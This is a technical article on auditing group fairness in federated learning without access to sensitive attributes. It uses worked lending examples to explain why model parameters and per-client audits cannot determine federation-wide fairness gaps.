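# Auditing group fairness in federated learning when sensitive attributes stay private

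## Federated learning and the numbers a group fairness audit needs

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be hospitals, banks or phones. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, to a central server that combines them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and proposed the method for data that people keep on their phones, such as photos and typed messages.

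A group fairness audit compares a model's results across groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or religion. It can test whether a lending model approves women less often than men, or whether a diagnostic model misses more illness in one ethnic group than in another. In the lending example, the auditor needs the total numbers of women and men the model approved and rejected, but not their names. In a federation, those totals are split among the clients, if the clients have recorded the attribute at all, and the parameters that reach the server do not contain them.

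### One round of federated averaging

The algorithm that McMahan and colleagues introduced, federated averaging, proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends each of them the current global model. Each client then runs ordinary gradient descent on its own records: it checks how far the model's predictions are off on a small batch, shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, and carries on like this for a set number of passes over its data. It sends the changed parameters wₖ back, and the server takes an average in which each client k counts in proportion to its number of records nₖ:

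w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here n is the total number of records across the clients. Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter. The new global value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. The server repeats the sum for every parameter (the smallest network in the 2016 experiments had 199,210), and the next round starts from the result. Apart from the parameters, the server needs to know only nₖ, the client's number of records, which does not show how many of those records belong to women.

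Averaging the clients' networks works because every client in a round starts from the same parameters. Averaging networks that started from different random values can give a very bad model. Letting clients do a lot of training between messages also saves bandwidth. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with a scheme in which clients send a single gradient each round.

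The weights also affect fairness. A client with many records has more influence on the average, and if its records do not resemble the wider population, the global model can perform badly for some groups. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the ways the averaging step can introduce bias.

### Hospitals and phones

Federations of hospitals and federations of phones use the same training loop but differ in most other ways. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls the first kind cross-silo and the second cross-device. A cross-silo federation typically has 2 to 100 clients, each an organisation that the server can identify and contact in every round. A cross-device federation can have up to ten billion clients. The server typically selects 50 to 5,000 devices for a round,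 and 5% or more of them are expected to drop out before it ends. Each device will probably take part only once in a training task.

Large technology companies have run cross-device systems for years. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Cross-silo projects have moved more slowly. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had experience of such projects, and found that adoption was limited more by trust, contracts and privacy law than by algorithms. Unclear evaluation standards were also an obstacle, and the paper names auditing tools as part of the solution.

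For an audit, what counts is who sits behind a client. A hospital treats both women and men and often records sex, so it can compare the two groups among its own patients. A phone usually has one owner, and that owner belongs to one group. Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues (2022), in *PrivFairFL*, give the example of a woman with a recommendation app: all the data on her phone belongs to the female group, so her phone has nothing to compare it with. (Even "one phone, one person" is a simplification. Avent and colleagues point out that it often fails, especially outside Western countries.)

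### Three definitions and eight counts

Let A be the sensitive attribute, with 0 for women and 1 for men. Let Y be the true outcome, with 1 for a borrower who repays, and let Ŷ be the model's decision, with 1 for approval. Three criteria come up again and again in audits:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)
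- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

Demographic parity holds when the model approves the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the approval rate among people who repay. Equalized odds also requires them to have the same false positive rate, which is the approval rate among people who default. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the last two criteria. When a rate that should match differs between two groups, the difference is the group fairness gap.

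A lender might run a new model on 1,000 past loans. Past loans are convenient because the lender knows how each one ended, whereas it would not know whether applicants it turned away would have repaid.

| Group | Outcome | Model approves | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Repaid | 150 | 50 |
| Women | Defaulted | 40 | 160 |
| Men | Repaid | 360 | 90 |
| Men | Defaulted | 30 | 120 |

Demographic parity doesn't depend on the outcome column, so four counts are enough: 190 women approved and 210 rejected, and 390 men approved and 210 rejected. The approval rates are 190/400 = 47.5% for women and 390/600 = 65% for men, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. Some auditors prefer the ratio of the two rates, which here is 0.73. This is below the 0.8 threshold of the "80% rule" from the legal literature on disparate impact.

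The other two criteria need the table split by whether the borrower repaid, which makes eight counts. Equal opportunity uses only the four counts for borrowers who repaid. Among them, the model approves 150 of 200 women (75%) and 360 of 450 men (80%), so the gap is 5 points. Equalized odds uses all eight counts because it also compares approval rates among borrowers who defaulted. The model approves 20% of each group there, so that gap is zero.

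The four coarser counts cannot replace the eight. If 180 of the 190 approved women had repaid instead of 150, and the total number of women who repaid were still 200, women's true positive rate would be 90% and the equal opportunity gap would shift to 10 points in their favour. The approval rates would not change, so neither would the demographic parity gap.

Most of the 17.5 points in the example come from a difference in repayment, since half of the women repaid compared with three quarters of the men. A perfect model, one that approved exactly the people who repay, would have a demographic parity gap of 25 points, larger than the flawed model's. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, and also because a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Their own criteria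 always allow the perfect model. But those criteria rely on the recorded outcome, so if past discrimination affected who managed to repay, equal opportunity will not detect it.

All three definitions depend only on the joint distribution of decision, attribute and outcome, not on the model's inputs or parameters. Hardt and colleagues observe that eight numbers describe this distribution completely when all three variables are binary, so an auditor needs only those eight numbers, however large the model is. They also prove that situations calling for different judgements of fairness can produce identical distributions, which means no test based only on the distribution can tell them apart. An auditor can use the eight numbers to establish that a gap exists and how large it is, but not what caused it.

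Counts are also useful in a federation because they can be added across clients. The total number of approved women who repaid is the sum of the clients' counts, and cryptographic protocols can compute that sum without revealing any single client's count.

### Measuring a gap, closing it, and fairness between clients

An auditor can measure a gap by filling in that table for a finished model. Closing the gap requires changing the model or its decisions, which generally takes more information, more often. A developer can reweight the training records by group, add a fairness penalty to the training objective, or set a separate approval threshold for each group after training. The threshold method of Hardt and colleagues needs the joint distribution once, to choose the thresholds. Unlike an audit, it then needs the sensitive attribute of every new applicant to determine which threshold applies.

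Research focuses far more on reducing unfairness than on measuring it. Salazar and colleagues found 48 works on group fairness in federated learning up to March 2025, and most of their taxonomy sorts methods for making models fairer. They describe two ways to detect unfairness. Clients can evaluate the model on their own data and send summary statistics, or the server can hold a validation set to which clients contribute samples. The second makes the calculations simple, but clients have to hand over real records with the sensitive attribute attached. A model that has been made fairer needs an audit as much as any other, so progress on these methods does not solve the measurement problem.

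In much of the federated learning literature, "fairness" instead means client fairness, where the model performs about equally well for every client. For example, the 2019 method paper *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* reports a lower variance of accuracy across devices at about the same average accuracy. Salazar and colleagues illustrate the concern with a loan model that works well for large banks but poorly for small ones.

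Unequal accuracy across clients is a real harm, but it is different from unequal accuracy across groups. Suppose a model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women at each of two banks, and each bank has equal numbers of men and women. Accuracy is 85% at both banks, so client fairness is perfect, but the model is less accurate for women at both. The two kinds of fairness are more closely related when the clients are phones, because each phone represents roughly one person. If accuracy were exactly equal on every phone, it would also be equal for women and men. However, client fairness methods only narrow the spread in accuracy, and the phones with the lowest accuracy may still belong mostly to one group. Equal accuracy also would not guarantee equal true positive rates.

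### What the server sees

In plain federated learning, the server receives each client's update separately. It never receives the records, outcomes or group labels, but an update can still reveal a lot about them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a keyboard model with one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. Training changes that parameter only if the user typed the word, so the server can tell which words the user recently typed by checking which entries of the update are nonzero.

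The server does not need to see each client's message, because the averaging formula uses only sums. Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' messages without learning any individual message. In its simplest form, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its message and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold 7, 5 and 9, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first and second share the number 30, the first and third share 62, and the second and third share 11. The first client sends 7 + 30 + 62 = 99. The second sends 5 − 30 + 11, which wraps to 86, and the third sends 9 − 62 − 11, which wraps to 36. Each message on its own looks random, but the three add up to 221, which wraps to 21, the same as 7 + 5 + 9.

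When a phone drops out, its partners' random numbers are left uncancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client give the others encrypted shares of its secrets, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the uncancelled numbers. A second mask protects a client whose message arrives after the server has counted it as dropped. The protocol works even if up to a third of the users drop out. With 1,024 users and about a million values each, it multiplies the data sent by 1.73.

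Daly and colleagues report that Google has used a later, more efficient version to train keyboard models. In describing the guarantee, they assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but analyzes everything it receives.

Secure aggregation hides each client's contribution but leaves the sum exact and visible. It doesn't change what the clients send, so if they send parameters, the server gets the sum of those parameters and still lacks the eight counts the audit needs.

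### Differential privacy

An exact total can expose a person. If a hospital publishes a count on Monday and again on Tuesday, and one patient joined in between, the difference reveals which cell of the table that patient is in. Differential privacy limits this sort of inference by putting randomness into whatever gets published. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper, define it as follows. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

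Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S)

One person's presence in the data can raise or lower the probability of any output the procedure might publish by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so the output is nearly as likely with the person as without. At ε = 1 it is about 2.7. A smaller ε means more privacy and, generally, more noise.

Differential privacy still allows people to learn about groups, so a fairness audit can use it. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an adversary knows that Alice smokes. A study linking smoking to lung disease lets the adversary conclude that she is at high risk, but the adversary would reach the same conclusion if she had never been in the study. Similarly, a noisy audit can establish that a model turns down too many women who would have repaid, while revealing very little about whether any particular woman was among the 1,000 borrowers.

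Values of ε vary widely in practice. Daly and colleagues report more than thirty Google keyboard models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. These values are for a slightly looser definition, which adds a tiny allowance δ (here 10⁻¹⁰) to the right-hand side of the inequality. The factor e^ε is 2.7 at the low end and close to 900,000 at the high end. At the high end, the inequality alone guarantees very little, though it is a worst-case bound and actual leakage may be far smaller. The guarantee also requires the server to add the noise honestly.

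The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what "one person's record" covers. Pentyala and colleagues protect a single training example, which is weaker than protecting everything on a user's phone. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, covers how to evaluate such claims.

### An open problem since 2019

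The survey by Avent and colleagues has a section titled "Fairness Without Access to Sensitive Attributes". It describes developers who build a personalised language model or a medical image classifier without knowing anything about the demographics of the people involved, and identifies measuring and correcting unfairness in that situation as a key area for research. Avent and colleagues saw promise in two techniques from outside federated learning, neither of which had yet been applied in a federation. One trains for the worst-case outcome across individuals, and the other calibrates predictions over many subsets of the data.

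They also suggested a different definition of fairness for next-word prediction, which has no "good" outcome comparable to getting a loan. Fairness there might simply mean that everyone gets a model that works. This definition suits a keyboard but is much less useful to a bank that has to show whether it turns down women who would have repaid.

Recent work still has trouble when the sensitive attribute is unavailable. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) offers guarantees for both privacy and fairness, but its algorithms need the sensitive attribute, and it leaves restricted access to that attribute as a possible extension. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) describes the outcome distributions for each group as information "that cannot be directly aggregated without violating privacy constraints". That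 is too strong as a general claim, because Pentyala and colleagues had already computed group statistics across a federation without any client disclosing its attribute. Their method does require each client to know the attribute and enter it into the encrypted computation, so a bank that has customers' sex on file could use the method, but a keyboard app that never asked for it could not.

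## Why model parameters do not determine group fairness

The server in a federation has more access than most outside auditors ever get. It holds the complete global model, and in plain federated learning it also receives every client's update in every round. It would be reasonable to expect that someone with all this could work out whether the model treats women and men differently. In general they cannot, however much computing power they have, because the same parameters are compatible with many different gaps. The argument is short:

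1. A group fairness gap depends on the joint distribution of the model's decision Ŷ, the true outcome Y and the sensitive attribute A.
2. The parameters fix only a function from features to decisions.
3. The same function can therefore produce different gaps, depending on who the applicants are and which group each of them belongs to.

The first point follows directly from the fairness definitions. *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) measures unfairness across a whole federation as the mutual information between decision and attribute, which is how much learning one reveals about the other. This measure depends only on the joint distribution of the two, and it equals zero exactly when demographic parity holds.

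A lending model might take income, loan size and years in work, weight them by its parameters, and approve everyone whose score passes a threshold. The parameters and threshold determine the decision for any given applicant, but not how many applicants have low incomes or how many of those are women. Training data shape the parameters, but very different datasets can lead to the same ones.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) calls a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. If several values fit that distribution equally well, the quantity is unidentifiable, and even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it. The fairness gap is unidentifiable for a server that observes only model parameters.

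### Two hundred applicants

Suppose a model that does not use sex approves loans for 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, so the demographic parity gap is 0. Now suppose the sex labels are reassigned among the same 200 people, still 100 of each, so that 80 of the approved applicants are men and 40 are women. The gap is now 0.4, although the model, the applicants' incomes and the decisions are unchanged.

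These are only two of the possibilities. If m of the approved applicants are men, the gap is

m/100 − (120 − m)/100 = (2m − 120)/100

There are only 100 women, so at least 20 of the 120 approved applicants must be men, and at most 100 can be. The gap can therefore lie anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8. Kallus and colleagues explain that, in general, a two-by-two table of decision and group has four unknown cells, but its row and column totals supply only three independent constraints, which leaves one value undetermined. The example also assumes that the server knows these totals, which the model parameters do not contain.

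The clients' updates do not determine the gap either. A client computes its update from the current parameters, its applicants' features and their recorded outcomes. If sex is not among the features, and the client does not use it to select or weight records, reassigning the sex labels does not change the calculation. With the same random batches, each client sends the same numbers in each round under both labellings. Any method that estimates the gap from those numbers therefore gives the same estimate for both labellings, and that estimate is off by at least 0.2 for one of them.

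The same construction works for equal opportunity if the labels are swapped only among borrowers who repaid. It fails for a model that approves everybody or nobody, because the gap is then zero under any labelling. Most lenders could recognise such a model without an audit.

The sex labels in the example can't be reassigned arbitrarily, because sex correlates with occupation, income and much else. Someone with census data could therefore dismiss many labellings as implausible. However, that information would come from the census rather than the model parameters, and inferring attributes from features usually still leaves a range of possible fairness gaps.

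Researchers in program verification found the same limit. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, built FairSquare, a tool that tries to prove mathematically whether a decision program is fair. FairSquare has full access to the program but also needs a "population model", which describes how traits are distributed among the people the program will judge. They tested 13 small classifiers that predict whether someone has a high income, each against three population models. They counted a classifier as fair if women's rate of high-income predictions was more than 0.85 times men's. Six classifiers were provably fair under the first population model and provably unfair under the second. Three of those six were decision trees that never read a person's sex.

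The first population model was artificial because it treated all traits as unrelated, which makes it easy for a program to be fair. The second included correlations learned from census data. The programs were identical in both tests, so the verdict changed only because the assumed population did. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), an earlier paper on this approach, describes a hypothetical government agency that publishes an official population model and requires organisations to check their algorithms against it.

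### Testing the model on the server's own records

A server can collect its own test records, including outcomes and sensitive attributes, without waiting for a government agency. It can then run the global model on these records, which supply the joint distribution that the parameters lack, so the audit needs nothing more from the clients.

Several federated methods already depend on such a dataset. Salazar and colleagues note that methods that adjust the averaging step to improve fairness typically use one. *Towards Multi-Objective Statistically Fair Federated Learning* (Mehrabi, de Lichy and colleagues, 2022) presents FedVal, in which the server scores each client's model for accuracy and group fairness on a validation set, then gives clients with better scores more weight in the average. In *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the server collects a small "root" dataset, enlarges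 it with synthetic records, and uses the root data to check the group fairness of every update.

An audit of this kind gives a valid result for the people in the test set, so the first thing to check is whether there are enough of them. With 100 women and 100 men and approval rates around 60%, chance alone gives the measured gap a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Synthetic records make the dataset larger but add no new information about the clients' applicants.

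A bigger test set does not help if its people differ from the clients' people in ways that affect the fairness gap. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out conditions under which a gap carries over from one population to another. For demographic parity, it is enough that the model's inputs have the same distribution within each group. The women in the test set have to resemble the clients' women, and the men the clients' men, but the proportion of women can differ. For equalized odds, the inputs have to match within each combination of group and outcome. For example, women in the test set who repaid have to resemble the clients' women who repaid.

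Suppose a model approves anyone who earns more than 30,000. If 60% of the women and 60% of the men in the server's test set earn more than that, the server measures a gap of 0 in approval rates. Its audit would miss an actual gap of 0.4 if 40% of the women and 80% of the men among the clients' applicants earn more than 30,000.

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions using 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service. On other cases from the same service, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points, so the model could have passed as fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were somewhat older, some skin conditions were more or less common among them, and the images differed, so none of the requirements for a gap to carry over was met.

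In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found a similar result with US census data. They trained models on one state to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested them on the other 49. The demographic parity gap between racial groups varied substantially from state to state, and a model adjusted to have no gap in its training state could have one in other states. The gap varied much less over time, and a model trained on national data from 2014 had almost the same gap in every year up to 2018.

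This bears on where a server should get its test records. Mehrabi and colleagues list five options:

| Source of the test records | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Data the organisation gathered before it adopted federated learning | They may go out of date |
| Public datasets | They may not represent the clients |
| Records that clients donate | Some data leave the clients after all |
| All clients test each other's models | Costly, and dishonest clients can give false scores |
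| A few clients act only as testers | Cheaper, but the testers can still be dishonest |

Judging by the census results, an organisation's own older records are probably a better choice than recent public data from elsewhere. But those results cover only one kind of prediction task over four years, and they may not hold for a hospital that has changed its scanners or catchment area. Donated records are the most direct remedy, provided the donors are typical of everyone else.

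Some methods try to allow for a mismatch between the test data and the population. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive upper limits on how unfair a model can become when the population changes by no more than a given amount. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates the worst gap over all populations within a chosen distance of the test sample. In 10,000 trials on home-equity credit data, each with a sample of 1,000 records, that worst-case figure was typically higher than the gap in the full dataset, as it should be. However, the samples came from that same dataset, so the trials mostly checked protection against sampling error. For a federation, someone has to decide how far the clients' applicants might differ from the test set, and that can't be measured from the parameters. Schrouff and colleagues have statistical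 tests for this kind of difference, but the tests require labelled records from the new population, and a server with enough of those could run the audit on them.

Even the newest techniques for auditing with few queries require group labels. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) starts from a pool of people whom the auditor has already sorted by group, and each query includes one person from every group.

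### Models that use the attribute

The example of the 200 applicants assumed a model that does not use sex. Many models do, either as an input or in the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Reassigning the labels would then change the updates the server receives. The updates therefore contain some information about the attribute, but this doesn't mean they determine the gap.

A rule might approve men who earn more than 30,000 and women who earn more than 40,000. Anyone who can read the parameters will see that women face a higher threshold, which is a serious finding that requires no test records. But the parameters do not determine the size or even the direction of the gap in approval rates between men and women. If every applicant earns more than 40,000, the rule approves them all and the gap is 0. If everyone earns 35,000, it approves every man and no women, and the gap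 is 1. If all the women earn 50,000 and half the men earn 20,000, it approves every woman and at most half the men, so the gap favours women. The parameters would fix the gap only if sex were the model's sole input.

An update can reveal a little more. In logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability pᵢ for each person i, the gradient for the weight on the sex column is

(1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) · aᵢ

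where yᵢ is 1 if the person repaid and aᵢ is 1 for men. Women contribute nothing to this sum, so a server that receives the gradient learns whether the model overestimates or underestimates repayment among the client's men as a whole. That is real information about a group (attacks that recover people's attributes from updates exploit the same sort of dependence), but it is not an approval rate.

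Suppose a model has a sex column but gives it zero weight, and predicts repayment correctly on average for both women and men at every income level. Its demographic parity gap is zero in a town where women and men earn the same, but may be large in a town where men earn more. The model makes no systematic errors in either town, so the gradient is zero in both, apart from random variation. The server would hold the same parameters and receive the same updates in both cases, even though sex is an input to the model.

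Clients can also use the attribute in the loss, for example by giving some groups' records more weight. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, tested this on predicting income from census data. When clients reweighted their records by sex, the equalized odds gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.045. When they reweighted by race, the gap between racial groups fell only from 0.514 to 0.367. Accuracy barely changed in either case. A server that knew its clients had reweighted their data would therefore have good reason to expect a smaller gap, but could not tell whether the remaining gap was closer to 0.05 or 0.4. Reweighting by sex also did not reduce the gap between racial groups, which was 0.521.

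### Traces of bias in the parameters

It might still be possible to recognise a biased model by some telltale pattern in its parameters. The main experiments of Chang and Shokri are the best evidence for this idea. They split US census data into 51 clients, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico, with 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records each. Small neural networks predicted income, public health insurance coverage or employment. Chang and Shokri trained them in three ways: each client alone, on all the data pooled in one place, and by federated averaging. They then measured the equalized odds gap on every client's own test records and averaged the results:

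| Task | Attribute | Each client alone | Pooled data | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income | Race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance | Sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance | Race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment | Sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment | Race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |

Chang and Shokri conclude that federated training can itself introduce bias, because it produced larger gaps than pooled training on the same data. The table supports this only for income, and only weakly. The gap by sex was 0.177 with pooled training and 0.198 with federated training, but this difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the pooled result across five runs (0.030). Pooling the data had also already made the gap larger than it was for clients training alone. On the other two tasks, federated averaging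 was about as fair as pooled training. A separate test with celebrity photographs showed a clearer difference, with gaps of 0.222 for pooled training and 0.264 for federated averaging.

The evidence that bias spreads between clients is more convincing. For each round of the income task, Chang and Shokri recalculated the average without one client's update and checked how the gaps at the other clients changed. Clients whose own models were most biased tended to make the shared model less fair for the other clients, and their influence grew as training went on. The least biased clients tended to make it fairer. As a result, clients that started with large gaps generally got a fairer model by joining the federation, while those with small gaps got a less fair model than they could have trained alone.

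Chang and Shokri traced much of this to a small part of the network. Sex was one of the inputs, and 104 of the 1,792 parameters, about 6%, acted directly on it. Local training at the most biased client made these parameters larger, and averaging spread the increase to every client. Multiplying the 104 parameters by 0.1 in the finished model cut the equalized odds gap from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell from 0.785 to 0.779. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, and lowered accuracy to 0.67. Rescaling the other parameters in the first layer made no significant difference.

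In this experiment, a server could have found those 104 parameters without knowing anyone's sex, because it only needed to know which input column held sex, and whoever designs the model knows that. It could then watch whether those parameters grew during training, or shrink them as a precaution. But Chang and Shokri needed test records labelled by sex to show that the parameters mattered and to measure the effect of rescaling them. The size of these parameters in a client's update was only moderately correlated with that client's bias, so a server could treat growth as a warning sign but could not calculate the fairness gap from it.

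If the input has no sex column, no parameters are obviously tied to sex. A model can pick up much of the same information from occupation or working hours, and the relevant parameters may be scattered across the network. Chang and Shokri leave this case to future work, and existing tools for locating bias inside neural networks do not solve it either. *NeuronFair* (2021) changes the sensitive attribute in the input and looks for neurons that react strongly, which works only if the attribute is an input. *FairFLRep* (2025) divides the data by sensitive attribute before comparing neurons, so someone has to supply the attribute labels.

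When training ignores the sensitive attribute, even a better search tool could not determine group fairness from the parameters alone. The parameters are the same under both labellings of the 200 applicants, so the tool would have to flag both labellings as unfair or flag neither.

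## Why each client's own audit does not add up to an overall audit

Neither the parameters nor a mismatched test set can replace data about the clients' applicants, so the next step is to ask the clients. A bank that records its customers' sex can run the global model on its own past loans and report the gap between women and men. But small gaps at every bank do not guarantee a small gap across the federation, and a federation with no overall gap can have large gaps at every bank.

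For demographic parity, the local gap at client k is

gₖ = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, S = k) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, S = k)

where S is the client that holds a person's record. The global gap ignores S and pools everyone's records:

G = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

Both are positive when the model approves men more often than women.

### Two banks with 100 applicants each

Hamman and Dutta use three loan examples to show how far the two gaps can diverge. With 100 applicants at each bank, the approvals look like this:

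| Decisions | Bank 1, women | Bank 1, men | Bank 2, women | Bank 2, men | Local gaps | Global gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both banks approve only men | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Bank 1 rejects everyone, Bank 2 approves everyone | 0 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 0 and 0 | 0.8 |
| Bank 1 approves only men, Bank 2 only women | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 and −1 | 0 |

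Suppose one bank rejects every applicant and another approves every applicant. Each treats women and men the same, so both pass their own audits. But if 90 of the 100 women apply to the first bank and 90 of the 100 men apply to the second, the model approves 10% of women and 90% of men overall. Conversely, if one bank approves all women and no men, the other approves all men and no women, and applicants of each sex are split evenly between the banks, then half of all women and half of all men get a loan, even though both banks discriminate.

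Some algebra shows where the difference comes from. Let mₖ be the share of the federation's men who are at client k, wₖ the share of its women, and rₖ the approval rate of women there. Then

G = Σₖ mₖ · gₖ + Σₖ (mₖ − wₖ) · rₖ

The sum of the terms mₖ · gₖ is a weighted average of the local gaps, so gaps of opposite sign cancel out. The remaining sum does not involve the local gaps. It grows when men are concentrated at clients with high approval rates and women at clients with low ones, and it accounts for all of the 0.8 in the example. If every client has the same proportion of women, this sum is zero and the local gaps average out to the global gap. Even then, the clients would have to report which sex each gap favours, because two banks that each report only "a gap of 1" could be favouring the same sex or opposite ones.

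Rychener, Kuhn and Hu (2025), in *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking*, prove more generally that averaging the clients' gaps, weighted by client size, does not always give the gap on the pooled data. This holds for any measure of the gap between two groups' predictions that is zero only when the predictions have the same distribution. For example, the gap is positive at both of the banks that favour opposite sexes but zero for the federation. An auditor can still add up the counts used to calculate the gaps.

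### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Hamman and Dutta use information theory to explain the disagreement between client audits and the overall audit. They measure global disparity as the mutual information between the sensitive attribute A and the decision Ŷ, written I(A; Ŷ), in bits. One bit is the most that a yes-or-no decision can reveal about an attribute with two values. Local disparity, I(A; Ŷ | S), is the same quantity calculated within each client S and averaged across clients, weighted by client size. Mutual information is never negative, so opposite biases at two clients cannot cancel out in this average.

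They then split the two disparities into three parts, one of which they share:

- Unique disparity is information about sex that the decision carries and the client's identity does not. It is 1 bit when both banks approve only men.
- Redundant disparity is information about sex that either the decision or the client's identity would give. It is 0.53 bits when one bank rejects everyone and the other approves everyone. A rejected applicant is probably a woman, but so is anyone who applied to Bank 1.
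- Masked disparity is information that appears only when the decision and the client are known together. It is 1 bit when the banks favour opposite sexes. An approval alone says nothing about the applicant's sex, while an approval from Bank 1 means the applicant is a man.

Global disparity is the unique part plus the redundant part, and local disparity is the unique part plus the masked part. Hamman and Dutta calculate the unique part as the lowest local disparity among all possible federations with the same tables of sex by decision and sex by client as the actual one. Subtracting the unique part from the actual global and local disparities gives the redundant and masked parts, respectively.

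If local disparity is zero, the unique and masked parts are also zero, so any global disparity must be redundant. Clean local audits therefore establish global fairness only if there is no redundant disparity. Redundant disparity is zero when every client has the same proportion of women, which an auditor can check without running the model. It is also zero when the local audits are clean and every client approves the same share of its applicants.

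In the other direction, a global disparity of zero establishes local fairness only if there is no masked disparity. Masked disparity is absent if the proportion of women among approved applicants is the same at every client, and so is the proportion among rejected applicants. An auditor can check this only with figures from each client, and could use those same figures to calculate the local gaps directly.

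Hamman and Dutta tested the theory on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. About a third of the people in it are women. They divided the records between two clients in three ways and trained a small neural network by federated averaging. Then they trained it again with a fairness penalty that each client calculated on its own data, as a client might after a bad local audit. The disparities are in bits:

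| Division of the records | Local | Global | Local, with penalty | Global, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |
| One client 90% women, the other 90% men | 0.0014 | 0.0431 | 0.0110 | 0.0626 |
| One client mostly high-earning men and low-earning women, the other the reverse | 0.1761 | 0.0317 | 0.0935 | 0.0418 |

A bound in the same work implies that, at 0.0359 bits, women's and men's rates of high-income predictions differ by at most 0.3. With the 90% split, the two clients would have found almost no disparity in their own audits, although global disparity was higher than with the random split. The local penalties also increased global disparity in both uneven splits. Those increases are small and have no error bars, so they are stronger evidence that local corrections can fail than that they do harm.

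Both uneven splits are extreme. In a milder test with two clients of equal size, one had 50% women and the other about 16%. Local disparity was 0.0368 bits and global disparity 0.0413, close enough that local audits would have given a roughly correct estimate of global disparity. Hospitals with similar proportions of women may therefore learn a good deal from local audits by sex. Local audits by race could still mislead the same hospitals if one treats mostly White patients and another mostly Black patients.

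### Clients with only one group

A phone with a single owner has records from only one group, so one of the two rates in its local gap is undefined. Even a bank with many female customers has no equal opportunity gap to report if none of the women in its records repaid. If every client is a single-owner phone, no client can report a gap, however unequally the model treats women and men. The global gap is still defined, because the women's rate comes from some phones and the men's rate from others.

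This problem does not show up in the information measure. On a phone with one owner, every record has the same sex, so the model's decisions carry no information about sex. Local disparity in a federation of such phones is therefore exactly zero for every model, and an auditor who took that zero as a sign of fairness would pass them all.

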